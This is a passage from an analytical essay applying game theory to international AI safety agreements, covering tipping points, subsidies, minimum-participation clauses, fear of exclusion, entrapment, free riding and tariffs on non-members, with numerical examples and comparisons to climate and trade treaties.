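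If agent 6 joins first, agent 1 also joins, because it gets 1 inside and only 0.85 outside. Agent 2 then joins for 2 instead of 1.7, and the process continues through agent 5. With six members already in, agent 7 gets 6 by joining instead of 5.95, so it joins, and agents 8, 9 and 10 follow. Any of agents 7 to 10 could also bring in everyone by joining first. Agent 5 could bring in only agents 1 to 4, because agent 6 would then get 5 inside and 5.1 outside. Agent 5 would itself get only 4 inside, compared with 4.25 outside, so if members were free to leave, it would do so and the other four would follow.

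Agent 10 would lose 8.5 by going first and end up only 0.5 better off. Agent 6 would lose 5.1 and end up 3.9 better off, so it is the natural one to approach. Heal and Kunreuther generally advise looking for the actors whose membership most benefits the others. In this example all members benefit the others equally, so the best candidate is the least reluctant agent that can still bring in the rest.

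Departures can also cascade. If agents 8, 9 and 10 left the full club, the other seven would stay, because even agent 7 would get 6 by staying and 5.95 by leaving. If agent 7 left as well, agent 6 would get 5 by staying and 5.1 by leaving, so it would leave, and then everyone else would too. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines such "domino exits" in federated learning, where organisations train a shared AI model without pooling their raw data. The operator cannot observe the point at which each participant would leave, so the paper proposes monitoring how total participation responds to changes in the rules.

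### Ways of getting started

Someone starting the ten-developer scheme could pay developers to join, insure them against being the only one to join, make membership take effect only if enough developers join, or recruit one very important member. The table shows what each method would cost in the running example.

| Method | Cost once all ten have joined | Highest possible cost | Rules out "none join"? |
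|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidies in ranked order | Just over 10 | Just over 10 | Yes |
| Guarantee of the full-membership payoff | 0 | 25 | Yes |
| Guarantee against losses | 0 | Just over 6 | Yes |
| Clause requiring six members | 0 | 0 | No |
| Conditional promises | 0 | 0 | No |
| First mover that counts as five members | 0 | 4, borne by the first mover | Yes, if it moves |

*Contracting for Coordination* (Halac, 2024) explains that the cheapest subsidies certain to work pay each participant as if only those ranked before it will join. The first developer gets just over 4 and joins whatever the others do. The second can count on the first, so just over 3 is enough. The next two get just over 2 and just over 1, the fifth gets a token amount, and the rest join unpaid. The promoter spends about 10 to create gains of 50, but identical developers receive different amounts only because they are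 ranked differently.

When participants differ in size, it can be cheaper to offer the largest the best terms. In one of Halac's examples, a firm raises one unit of capital from a small investor and two from a large one, and its chance of success is proportional to the total invested. The firm pays 0.4 in returns if the large investor gets the better rate and 0.5 if the small one does. For an AI agreement, this could mean paying the richest states most, which would be hard to defend politically.

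Such a scheme also has to be public, because a developer accepts less than 4 only if it knows that the promoter has paid others enough to join. Miklós-Thal and Shaffer (2017) find in *Private contracting with externalities* that these divide-and-conquer offers can arise when everyone can see them, but not when offers are private and an unexpected offer does not change a participant's beliefs about what the others have received. Public messages may even eliminate the extra cost of reassuring people. Yuan describes a mechanism in *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* in which team members choose between two public messages that determine their bonuses, and the organiser pays nothing extra for their uncertainty about one another.

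Heijmans (2023), in *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, argues for smaller subsidies that treat identical participants equally. He again uses slight uncertainty to determine which equilibrium occurs, so a subsidy only has to make the average gain positive. If joining cost 6 in the running example, the average gain would be −1.5. A subsidy of a little over 1.5 per developer, or a little over 15 in total, would bring everybody in, compared with 21 for ranked payments.

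Heijmans also warns against heavy subsidies when nobody yet knows which option is best. He recounts how the US Navy's early preference for light-water nuclear reactors helped that design dominate, although evidence now suggests that two rival designs were better. Large payments for adopting an immature method of testing AI could entrench it in the same way.

A promoter may be able to guarantee members' payoffs at no cost. In *The Global Climate Game*, Heijmans proposes a "network subsidy" that raises each member's payoff to what it would be if everyone had joined. A developer who joins then gets 5 regardless of what the others do, so all ten join and the promoter pays nothing. If only five joined, the promoter would owe each of them 5, or 25 in total. In this example, covering members' losses plus a token amount would be enough, and would limit the promoter's exposure to just over 6. But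 a guarantee works only if participants trust the guarantor to pay, and money may not compensate a state for leaked secrets.

A minimum-participation clause delays an agreement until a set number of actors have ratified it. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all international environmental treaties have one. If the testing scheme needs six members to start, signing is safe, because nobody pays anything until there are six signatures, and every member then gains at least 1. The scheme may still not start, because a developer that expects no other signatures has no particular reason to sign.

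A minimum participation clause can help even if outsiders get the same benefits as members. In the earlier game, where membership was worth 2 for each other member, joining cost 7 and outsiders got everything free, nobody joined. If a clause requires eight members, each of eight signatories gets 14 − 7 = 7, and gets nothing if it withdraws and the agreement ends. The two outsiders get 16 each, so everyone would rather be an outsider. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, ask why countries with an incentive to free ride accept such clauses. In their model, the countries negotiate the threshold, and a binding clause holds together a coalition of some of them.

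The remaining members may not want to carry out the threat. If one of the eight withdrew, the other seven would still get 5 each by continuing, so they would be tempted to waive the clause. The threat is much more believable at a threshold of five, because four members would each lose 1 by continuing. But a five-member agreement is worth only 1 to each member. A threshold of ten would produce the best result for everyone but give each actor a veto.

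Conditional promises let participants set their own thresholds. Each of the ten developers could promise to join if at least five others did, and a neutral body could collect the promises and admit everybody at once. The two developers considering a common report format could do the same, since a willing developer loses nothing by promising to adopt it if the other does. *Contractual Chains* shows that such arrangements can work without everyone signing a common text. Parties who can contract only with their neighbours in a network can still reach an efficient outcome through a process that lets them form or revise contracts in sequence, provided the network connects everybody. The result rests on the assumption that an outside authority enforces payments and can verify what each party does. Companies under one legal system might come close to this, but rival states would not.

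A developer whose membership is valuable enough to the others could get them to join without any of these devices, by joining first. Suppose its membership is worth 5 to each of the others. Once it joins, each of them gains at least 1 by following. The first developer loses 4 until the others join, and then gets 9 − 4 = 5.

Potential members may worry about how the first mover will use its position. Katz and Shapiro describe a similar problem for a monopoly seller. Its customers expect high prices to keep the network small, so they are willing to pay less. The seller can earn lower profits than it would with a competitor, and it would gain if it could commit to selling more. A country that founds a testing scheme might likewise attract more members by giving up the power to change the rules on its own.

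### When new members add less

The running example assumes that every new member adds as much as the one before, but with pooled reports each new member adds less. In the earlier example, where each developer has a 0.3 chance of noticing a failure, a second developer raises the group's chance by 21 percentage points, but a tenth would raise it by only 1.2. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), which models institutions that learn jointly from their data, also assumes that each additional participant brings less benefit as the group grows. It weighs this benefit against the costs of compliance and leakage.

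Leaks can make a larger group worse. Suppose each member has an independent 2 per cent chance a year of leaking the shared reports. Learning of a failure is still worth 10 to each developer. The table shows each member's average payoff if a leak lowers everyone's payoff by either 10 or 30.

| Members | Chance of noticing the failure | Chance of a leak | Payoff if a leak costs 10 | Payoff if a leak costs 30 |
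|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.7% | 5.9% | 5.98 | 4.81 |
| 5 | 83.2% | 9.6% | 7.36 | 5.44 |
| 9 | 96.0% | 16.6% | 7.93 | 4.61 |
| 10 | 97.2% | 18.3% | 7.89 | 4.23 |

The best size is nine members if the loss from a leak is 10 and five if it is 30. With a loss of 30, expanding from five members to ten reduces each member's payoff by more than a fifth, yet a tenth developer would still want to join because it would get only 3 by working alone. Demand to join is therefore a poor reason to keep expanding, particularly since the applicants with the weakest monitoring have the most to learn and the least to contribute. If the strongest contributors leave in response, the remaining members have less reason to stay. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* finds that a federation can unravel through this kind of adverse selection unless it adopts a mechanism to prevent it.

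Crowding has a similar effect. Suppose the staff of the ten-developer testing scheme can serve only seven members properly, and each additional member lowers the value of membership by 1 instead of raising it. Seven members get 6 − 4 = 2 each. An eighth would gain 1 by joining, but each of the other seven would get 1 instead of 2, reducing the group's total from 14 to 8. Open membership would therefore make the scheme too large.

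Some crowding is temporary. Narita and Wagner assume that switching costs rise with the number of countries switching at the same time, because the firms that install new equipment have limited capacity. A shortage of trained inspectors would have the same effect, and a scheme could admit members in stages to ease it. But staged admission brings back the frontrunners' problem, since early members have to trust that the others will follow.

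A large membership can also make it harder to change the rules. Heal and Kunreuther think that 192 countries have too many different interests to reach consensus on deep emissions cuts, and they note that major oil and coal producers can block agreement. If each member has an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting to a new testing rule, a group that needs unanimity adopts it 77 per cent of the time with five members, 60 per cent with ten, and almost never with 192. Majority voting would help, but it might bind a state to rules it opposed, which makes joining riskier. A small group could instead write the rules before inviting others, although Heal and Kunreuther question whether countries would adopt a treaty they had no part in drafting.

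## Why staying out can become costlier over time

An actor that stays out of a growing agreement can lose in two ways. It may miss out on benefits that members receive, while its own position stays the same. Or the agreement may leave it worse off than if nobody had joined. In the ten-developer scheme, joining lowers a developer's payoff by 4 but raises it by 1 for each other member, so a lone holdout forgoes a net gain of 5. Its payoff is still 0, so it is no worse off than if nobody had joined.

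Suppose now that each member also lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5, perhaps because buyers switch to developers that have passed the shared tests. The outside payoff becomes U(k) = −0.5k, so joining is better than staying out when k − 4 exceeds −0.5k. This requires three other members, down from five before.

| Other members | Payoff from joining | Outside payoff, no imposed loss | Gain from joining, no imposed loss | Outside payoff, loss of 0.5 per member | Gain from joining, loss of 0.5 per member |
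|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | 9.5 |

A developer that joins three others gets −1, which is better than the −1.5 from staying out but worse than the 0 it had before the scheme began. Because staying out now brings a loss, a smaller group can also lead the rest to join. Three founders lose 2 each at first, but a fourth developer would then join, and the others would follow. Full membership is still worth only 5, so the incentive to join has nearly doubled even though members get nothing more.

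The gap between members and outsiders can widen because more actors join or because the terms change while membership stays the same. It also matters whether an outsider's losses come from staying out now or from having stayed out in the past. For example, if the entry fee has risen, an outsider has lost by waiting but also has less reason to join today.

### Knowledge, markets and rules

Members of a shared incident database build up an archive that outsiders lack. Suppose they add ten useful reports a year, and a fifth of the old ones go out of date each year. The archive holds 10 useful reports after one year, 18 after two and about 24 after three, but it never exceeds 50, because at that size ten reports would go out of date each year, as many as members add. Outsiders therefore fall further behind only while members add useful reports faster than old ones go out of date. Leaks also limit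 the gap. If every report reaches outsiders after two years, they are never more than 18 useful reports behind.

How much an outsider loses by waiting also depends on what it receives when it joins. If it can then read the whole archive, it has lost only the use it would have made of the reports in the meantime. Skills are harder to pass on, and a government whose inspectors missed five years of joint exercises can't catch up by reading about them. In both cases the outsider has mostly missed a benefit rather than been made worse off, unless members use what they have learned to take its customers.

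The economist Richard Baldwin proposed the domino theory of trade blocs in 1993. In VoxEU's *Contagious FTAs*, he and Dany Jaimovich explain how one free trade agreement can lead to others. When two countries remove tariffs between themselves, buyers switch to suppliers inside the agreement. Exporters in excluded countries lose sales and press their governments for agreements, including ones those governments had previously shunned. Each new agreement diverts more trade and puts pressure on further countries.

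A similar process could spread the recognition of AI certificates. Suppose developers in countries A and B each sell 50 in a third country's market. If that country recognises only A's certificates, A's sales rise to 65 and B's fall to 35. If it recognises both, cheaper systems attract extra buyers and each sells 60. Recognition requires inspections that cost A 8 and B 20. B would gain only 15 in sales by joining first, less than its inspections cost, so it stays out. A joins because the same gain exceeds its cost of 8. B can now raise its sales from 35 to 60, a gain of 25, so it joins too. After inspection costs, A ends with 52 and B with 40, compared with 50 each at the start.

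Baldwin and Jaimovich tested the theory on data on more than a thousand trade deals between pairs of countries. They built an index of how many agreements a country's trading partners had signed, weighted by how much those markets mattered to its exporters. With this weighting, an agreement between the United States and Mexico can count for more in Chile's index than one between Chile and Brazil counts in the United States' index. The index did well at explaining which agreements countries signed. Most rival explanations worked when tested alone, but their effects weakened or disappeared once the index was included.

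*Are free trade agreements contagious?* (Baldwin and Jaimovich, 2012), the published version of the test, found that the effect held up across different samples and statistical methods. It found no support for the popular idea that countries turn to regional agreements because global talks are slow. The results are good evidence that exclusion from markets changes what governments do, but weaker evidence that excluded countries join the agreement that hurt them, since they can also make up for lost sales by signing a deal with another country. Baldwin and Jaimovich also acknowledge that the theory explains how a few initial shocks spread, but not what causes them.

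An outsider's market losses keep growing only if each new member is a market where the outsider's companies sell and compete with companies from member countries. The losses stop growing once all such markets have joined. A country with a large domestic market, or one whose developers mainly sell to other outsiders, may lose little. Even where the losses are large, they will lead a government to join only if the companies losing sales have enough influence to change its mind.

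Outsiders also have no vote on the rules. Suppose the founders of the ten-developer scheme choose a test that suits their own systems, so that complying costs them 4 but costs a developer with a different design 6. With nine others inside, that developer still gains by joining, but only 3 instead of 5. If the members then add a rule each year that raises its cost by 1, after three years it would gain nothing by joining and would stay out from then on. Rules written without an outsider increase what it loses by having stayed out, but they can also permanently remove its reason to join.

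If the same developer suffers an imposed loss and gets −4.5 outside, it will join at any cost up to 13.5. Founders who can hurt outsiders therefore have more freedom to write rules that suit only themselves. Whether the disadvantage keeps growing depends on whether members keep adding rules that are difficult to reverse. Reviewing the rules regularly and giving new members a full vote would limit it.

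### Late entry and the fear of exclusion

A club's threat to charge latecomers more is hard to believe when the existing members want the latecomer to join. In the ten-developer scheme, a tenth member is worth 1 to each of the other nine, so together they would lose 9 by keeping it out and have good reason to offer it a discount. Ellingsen and Paltseva found the same weakness in the island example, where the family that bought the cable preferred to sell access afterwards.

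The threat to turn away latecomers is believable when places are scarce. In the version of the scheme whose staff could serve only seven members properly, an eighth would gain 1, but the other seven would each lose 1. The eighth member's gain would be too small to compensate them, so they would turn it away. A developer that expects this has a reason to join early, and possibly to accept a club it would otherwise find disappointing.

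Fear of being excluded can keep a whole group in clubs of the wrong size. *Fear of exclusion* (Joshi, 2024) models identical players who care only about how many members their club has. In its example with eight players, a club of s members gives each of them 10s − s² in every period. The best size is five, which gives each member 25. A club of three gives each member 21, and a club of two gives each member 16.

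Joshi shows that eight players can remain in two clubs of three and one of two, even though they would do better overall in one club of five and one of three. If one club of three merged with the club of two, each member's payoff would rise from 21 to 25 in the former and from 16 to 25 in the latter, and nobody in the other club would lose anything. The three refuse to merge because they expect the larger club to break up.

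In each period, players take turns in a random order to propose a new club, which forms if everyone invited agrees. Members of the club of five expect it to fail, so the first to move invites two others to form a club of three. They accept because they prefer a secure 21 to the risk of being one of the two left out. The club of five then breaks up, as expected. Members of a club of three can avoid this risk by staying in it.

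Joshi puts a player's chance of ending up in the club of two at one in ten, which makes the average payoff after a break-up 20.5. Merging then gives 25 for one period and an average of 20.5 afterwards, which is no better than a constant 21 if players value each period's payoff at least eight ninths as much as the previous one's. The one in ten chance looks too low, because two of the five members end up in the club of two, so each would face a two in five chance if the order were random. The average would then be 19, and merging would be no better than a constant 21 if players valued each period's payoff at least two thirds as much as the previous one's. The result therefore holds for less patient players than the published numbers suggest.

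The argument depends on three features of the model. First, players cannot commit to staying in the club of five. Second, a break-up can leave them in a worse club; otherwise nobody would fear a break-up. Third, the game has no final period. If it had a known end date, a club of five would survive the last period, so players could trust it in the period before, and so on back to the start.

The model also has many equilibria, some of them efficient, so it shows that fear of exclusion can trap a group but not how often this happens. Fear need not make clubs too small, either. *A "Tragedy of the Clubs"* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2002) describes equilibria in which too many players enter a club that produces a good they can keep from outsiders. Joshi's result is an argument for long membership terms in AI agreements. Two allies might refuse to open a successful pact to three more countries because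 they doubt that the larger group would last, and a binding commitment from all five would remove that doubt.

### Penalties

Members can also penalise outsiders deliberately, for instance by taxing their exports. As the club grows, the penalties on each outsider can become harsher because more members impose them, while each member can spend less because fewer outsiders remain. If a member spends 0.1 on penalising each outsider, it spends 0.7 when there are three members and seven outsiders, but only 0.1 when there are nine members and one outsider.

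Penalties for staying out last only as long as members are willing to impose them. A member that depends on an outsider's chips or customers may make an exception, and others may follow. A group faces a similar problem when it expels one of its own members. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) considers groups whose members don't want the group to shrink, so expelling a cheat hurts everyone who remains. This makes the threat of expulsion doubtful, but the paper shows that it can still sustain cooperation, even in a game with a fixed number of rounds.

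### When staying out becomes cheaper

The disadvantage of staying out may also shrink over time. Outsiders can read leaked results or buy a substitute for what members withhold. They can also wait until the first members have made the serious mistakes.

Early adopters can make it easier for others to follow, as happened with unleaded petrol. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) recounts that the United States introduced it first and paid the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries. Other countries could then adopt it more cheaply, which is partly why it spread. Germany switched before Italy, and because many Germans drove to Italy on holiday, petrol stations in parts of Italy were selling unleaded fuel before the law required it.

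A falling entry cost makes joining more attractive, but it also gives each actor a reason to wait. Suppose members of the ten-developer scheme need testing equipment that costs 12 this year and 6 next year, after the first users have fixed its faults. With nine others inside, a developer that waits a year forgoes 5 and saves 6, so it waits. If all ten reason this way, nobody uses the equipment and its faults remain. Imposing a loss on outsiders could end the delay. If outsiders also lose 4.5, a developer that waits a year loses 9.5 in total and saves only 6.

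Heal and Kunreuther cite a study by Ulrich Wagner, who found from the timing of ratifications that each country joining the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, made others more likely to join. This could be because outsiders were losing more or because joining was getting easier, and evidence that countries follow one another does not show which.

Growing danger can make staying out more attractive. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2026) models twelve regions that choose how much carbon to emit and whether to belong to a climate coalition. Members set their emissions to maximise their combined payoff, so they take account of the damage they do to one another, while outsiders consider only the damage to themselves. As the world warms, each extra tonne of carbon does more harm, and members cut their emissions by more than outsiders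 do. Joining therefore requires a larger sacrifice, while outsiders continue to benefit from the members' cuts.

In the main simulation, all twelve regions start in the coalition, but some leave as temperatures rise. India leaves at 2°C of warming, around 2046, when a climate tipping event becomes possible. This event is an abrupt change that doubles the damage from any given temperature. It happens in 2060 in the simulation, and the region labeled Other Asia then leaves too. The United States, the European Union, Japan and the other high-income countries stay throughout.

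The threat of tipping encourages everyone to cut emissions as a precaution, but it also makes free riding more tempting. In the simulation, the second effect is larger, so the threat raises total emissions. The annual risk of tipping is small, at about 0.35 per cent when warming reaches 2.5°C.

These results come from a calibrated model, and Cai and colleagues prove the widening gap in emissions only for identical regions that get no special benefits from membership. Their simulations show the same general pattern under different assumptions about damages and the benefits of emissions, but which countries leave can vary. For example, the European Union leaves and later returns when damage rises more steeply with temperature. The finding that the coalition shrinks is therefore more reliable than any prediction about India.

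This result seems to conflict with the models of an AI race in which a higher risk of catastrophe made countries more willing to pause. The two cases differ in how much danger each actor creates. In the race models, a country's own AI programme could cause the catastrophe, so it had a selfish reason to stop. A single region adds only a little to global warming, so it can leave most of the prevention to others. A state with a small AI programme may be in a similar position, even if it fully accepts that AI is dangerous.

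Cai and colleagues also compare two ways of keeping regions in the coalition. One raises members' payoffs through shared technology and lower tariffs among themselves. The other reduces outsiders' payoffs through sanctions. At the same nominal strength of 0.6 per cent, the two methods produce coalitions of similar size, but membership benefits produce a substantially higher total payoff and sanctions produce larger cuts in emissions. The advantages of sanctions shrink if members bear half of the losses they impose. To keep all twelve regions in, both methods have to become stronger as temperatures rise, and sanctions have to be stronger than membership benefits throughout.

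An agreement can have many members either because it offers them a lot or because it has made staying out worse, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of members.

### Clubs with entrapment

In 2003, the economist Avinash Dixit described how people can join a club whose existence makes them worse off. Heal and Kunreuther (2010) present his theory as one case of a general pattern, in which one person's choice makes the same choice more attractive to others. They give the QWERTY keyboard as a possible example. If a better layout would let everybody type faster, all typists might gain by switching together, but a typist who switched alone would have to buy a special keyboard and couldn't use other people's. They also cite research on delinquent boys, most of whom had no particular wish to steal cars but lost status if they refused after others had agreed.

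If membership is worth less, the ten developers can end up staying in a scheme that leaves them all worse off than having no scheme. Suppose each other member adds only 0.2 to a member's payoff, instead of 1. Joining still lowers a developer's payoff by 4, and each member still lowers an outsider's payoff by 0.5. If all ten join, each gets 1.8 − 4 = −2.2. A developer that left would get −4.5, so nobody leaves, even though everyone would get 0 if the scheme didn't exist.

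No developer can escape the trap alone, although they could all escape by dissolving the scheme together. If nobody has joined, the first member would get a payoff of −4, and an outsider prefers to join only once six others have. The trap can therefore start only if a group of founders expects to gain from the scheme, or if developers widely believe it will form whatever anyone does.

Entrapment can also keep agents out of a good club. In Heal and Kunreuther's original example with ten agents, agent 10 gains 0.1 by leaving a full club. Its departure gives agent 9 a reason to leave, then agent 8, and so on until everyone has left. The other nine lose about 40 between them. Governments worried about being dragged into a bad agreement therefore also have reason to worry that one reluctant participant may deprive them of a good one.

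### Removing the status quo

States that create an institution others feel forced to join may benefit from it. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber argues that a few powerful states often create international institutions. *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (Gruber, 2004) argues that the most influential states are those least unhappy with the status quo, or those that can remove it from the available options. His main case is European monetary cooperation, whose founders were able to remove the status quo. Other states could then join the new arrangement or remain outside it, but they could no longer choose to keep things as they had been.

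This can happen in the ten-developer scheme if six founders write rules that suit themselves. Suppose joining costs each founder 1 but still costs each of the other four developers 4. Each member gains 0.2 for every other member, and each outsider loses 0.5 for every member.

| Situation | Each founder | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| No club | 0 | 0 |
| Only the founders join | 0 | −3 |
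| All ten join | 0.8 | −2.2 |

The founders replace the top row with the second by forming the club. The other four then prefer to join, and the founders gain 0.8 each. Overall, the founders gain 4.8 and the other four lose 8.8.

The four could offer the founders 6 not to start the club. Each founder would then get 1, and each of the four would pay 1.5 instead of losing 2.2, so everyone would be better off than with full membership. But paying would encourage other groups to make similar threats, and there may be nobody to enforce the founders' promise.

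Gruber's argument helps explain why a state might sign an agreement it dislikes, but it is less certain whether it explains the general growth of international institutions. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book *Ruling the World*, Rosecrance credits him with new insights into why states join institutions when balance-of-power considerations suggest they should not, but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

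Members can still face this kind of pressure after joining. When a club requires unanimity, its least efficient member can hold everyone to the level of effort it prefers. Berglöf, Burkart and colleagues show in *Club-in-the-club* that the other members can overcome this veto by threatening to form an inner group, which may coerce the reluctant member into doing more. Majority voting prevents such inner groups from forming. An AI agreement that begins by promising unanimous decisions might therefore protect a cautious member less than it expects.

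### Whether joining shows a gain

Supporters of an agreement often point to its membership as proof that it benefits everyone who joined. By the joining condition, a state that joins has shown, at most, that it prefers membership to being outside now that the others have joined. To have gained from the agreement's existence, it must prefer membership to what it had when nobody was a member:

V(k) − c > U(0)

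If the agreement has not made outsiders worse off, so that U(k) is at least U(0), a state that prefers membership to staying out also meets this test. In the original ten-developer scheme, a lone outsider gets 0 whether or not the scheme exists, so a developer that willingly joins nine others gains from the scheme. When the agreement makes outsiders worse off, as in the entrapment example, a state may prefer membership and still fail the test.

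A developer may prefer membership to staying out because it overestimates how many others will join. If it joins the original scheme expecting nine other members and finds only three, its payoff is −1. It may still stay for a time because it hopes more will join, or because leaving would be embarrassing.

In the domino theory, exporters who lose sales lobby their government for a new agreement, which may benefit them without benefiting the country as a whole. An AI company might similarly persuade its government to accept intrusive inspections because it needs access to foreign customers. The government's signature would be good evidence that the company expected to gain, but weaker evidence that the rest of the country would.

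States that benefited when they joined may no longer benefit. Continued membership shows only that leaving now looks worse than staying. If members have closed their own testing laboratories in the meantime, leaving has become more expensive, so their decision to stay is weaker evidence that they benefit. A better test would be whether members would vote to create the agreement again if the alternative were no agreement for anyone.

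Whether joining under such pressure is voluntary depends partly on the definition of "voluntary." The four developers in the table could have stayed out, but the founders had made that option worse, and none of the four wanted either remaining choice. By this standard, an agreement that offers new benefits is also a threat if it deliberately makes outsiders worse off. Otherwise, it is only an offer.

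Still, the losses from staying out are not always unjust. If customers prefer an AI system that has passed a demanding test, developers without a certificate lose sales, but the customers have done nothing wrong. A reluctant country has a much stronger complaint if members try to make it join by cutting off trade unrelated to safety.

The main reply to the charge of coercion is that outsiders may already have been imposing risks on other people. The payoff of 0 with no club then looks less like a fair starting point, because it depends partly on others bearing those risks. Suppose each of the ten developers in the entrapment example imposes an expected harm of 3 on the public, and the shared tests would remove it. Membership leaves the developers worse off by 22 in total, but the public gains 30, so pressure that traps all ten would do more good than harm.

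Whether pressure to join does more good than harm depends on the size of the risk. If each developer imposes a harm of only 1, the public gains 10 and the developers lose 22. Gains and losses balance when the harm is 2.2 per developer. Supporters of pressure therefore need to estimate how much harm outsiders cause and how much of it membership would prevent.

The reply also justifies pressure only on those who create the risk. It does not justify penalising a country that has no advanced AI projects, or a developer that stays out but submits to equally strict tests elsewhere. It does not justify rules that suit the founders without making anyone safer, either. Members have an interest in exaggerating the danger from outsiders, especially commercial rivals, so they are poor judges of whether the pressure is justified. An independent body might judge more fairly, but the states with the most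 advanced AI would have to let it examine their projects too.

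## Free riding and penalties for non-members

If shared testing makes AI safer, it also benefits developers that stay out, which the ten-developer example has so far ignored. Suppose each member gives every outsider a benefit of 0.5, while joining still subtracts 4 from a member's payoff and each other member still adds 1. An outsider facing k members gets 0.5k by staying out and k − 4 by joining, so it prefers to join only when k is above 8. That requires all nine other developers to be members already, whereas five were enough without the benefit to outsiders. Even with all nine in, joining raises its payoff only from 4.5 to 5.

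If the spillover were 0.6, a lone outsider would get 5.4, which is more than it would get by joining, so nobody would ever join. In general, if members keep a share e of the benefit to themselves, joining is worthwhile only when e × k exceeds 4, where k is the number of other members. Even with nine other members, that share must be at least about 45 per cent.

### Why large agreements unravel

A coalition is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. With m members, the two conditions are

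V(m − 1) − c ≥ U(m − 1)

V(m) − c ≤ U(m)

With a spillover of 0.5, full membership of the ten-developer scheme passes both tests. An empty scheme also passes, because a lone member would get −4. Every size in between fails one or the other.

The cost of joining this scheme stays at 4 however many developers belong. But in a climate agreement, members usually have more reason to cut emissions as the group grows, because each cut benefits more members, so leaving saves more. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) uses the term "small coalition paradox" for the result that such agreements either stay small or require little of their members.

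His simple model has identical countries, damage proportional to global emissions, and costs that rise with the square of the amount each country cuts. In suitable units, each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts *a* units pays *a*²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained. A coalition of *m* countries counts the benefit to all its members, so each member cuts *m* units.

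If one member leaves, its own cut falls from m to 1, which saves it (m² − 1)/2. The remaining m − 1 countries each cut one unit less because they have one fewer member to consider. Total cuts fall by m − 1 because of the leaver and by another m − 1 because of the others, so the leaver loses 2(m − 1).

| Members before departure | Saving from leaving | Loss from leaving | Net gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
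| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | 31.5 |

The saving from leaving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while the loss grows only in proportion to it, so a member gains by leaving whenever the coalition has more than three members. A member of a group of three is indifferent, which is why the answer is "two or three". This answer does not depend on the number of countries or how harmful emissions are. Nordhaus breaks ties in favor of the lower number, so ten identical countries form five pairs. Their carbon price is twice what it would be without cooperation, but only a fifth of the efficient level.

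The economist Scott Barrett had reached a similar conclusion in 1994. In *Tiered Climate Clubs*, Iverson (2024) summarises this line of research as showing that stable coalitions that pursue their full joint gains typically have at most three members, and that large ones form only when there is little to gain from cooperating.

The simpler game in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg 2019) also gives a stable coalition of three, the size at which the others would stop contributing if any member left. A player who contributes adds 2 to everybody's payoff, including its own, while a player who doesn't contribute keeps 5. Three members who all contribute get 6 each. If one left, the other two would get only 4 each by continuing, so they would stop, and the leaver would get 5. With four members, each gets 8, but a leaver gets 11 because the other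 three keep contributing.

This is less discouraging for AI than for climate, because a coalition of three could include most of the actors that matter if only a few are at the frontier. A testing scheme with fixed obligations also avoids the rising cost that breaks up Nordhaus's coalitions, though it might do so by requiring very little of its members.

### A tariff on non-members

A group can punish a free rider by abandoning its own efforts, but this hurts the punishers too. Nordhaus calls such a punishment an internal penalty, because it uses only the payoffs of the original game. In Gan's model, the threat to resume an AI race is an internal penalty, and it is least believable when a race is most dangerous. An external penalty uses some other relationship, such as trade.

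In Nordhaus's climate club, each member keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target and charges a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He prefers this tariff to a charge on the carbon in each import because most emissions come from goods and services that are not traded internationally. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 per cent of the electricity it generates, so a charge on the carbon in its exports would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

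His model covers 15 regions in a single period. He tried 44 combinations of four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, and eleven tariffs, from 0 to 10 per cent. In each case the target price equalled the global social cost of carbon, the worldwide damage from one more ton. A computer algorithm repeatedly picked random groups of regions and let them join or leave if every region in the group gained. It stopped when it found no more groups whose members would all gain. This test is stricter than internal and external stability, which consider one country at a time.

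Without a tariff, no region joined at any target price. The coalition collapsed even when the simulation began with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty.

The table gives the model's figures for the United States, in billions of 2011 dollars a year, at a target of $25 when all other high-income countries belong.

| | Joins, no tariff | Stays out, no tariff | Joins, 4% tariff | Stays out, 4% tariff |
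|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect on trade | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States loses a net $8.2 billion by joining if there is no tariff on non-members, and gains $44.1 billion if there is one. Of this $52.3 billion difference, $36.7 billion comes from charging the regions that remain outside. The last region to join would not receive this gain, because there would be no outsiders left to charge. If every other region belonged and imposed a 2 per cent tariff, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion in trade, only slightly more than the $8.2 billion it would save.

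At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, tariffs of 2 or 3 per cent are enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. At $50, a 5 per cent tariff achieves more than 90 per cent of the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, some regions stay out even with a 10 per cent tariff. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produces a lower average carbon price worldwide than the $50 target.

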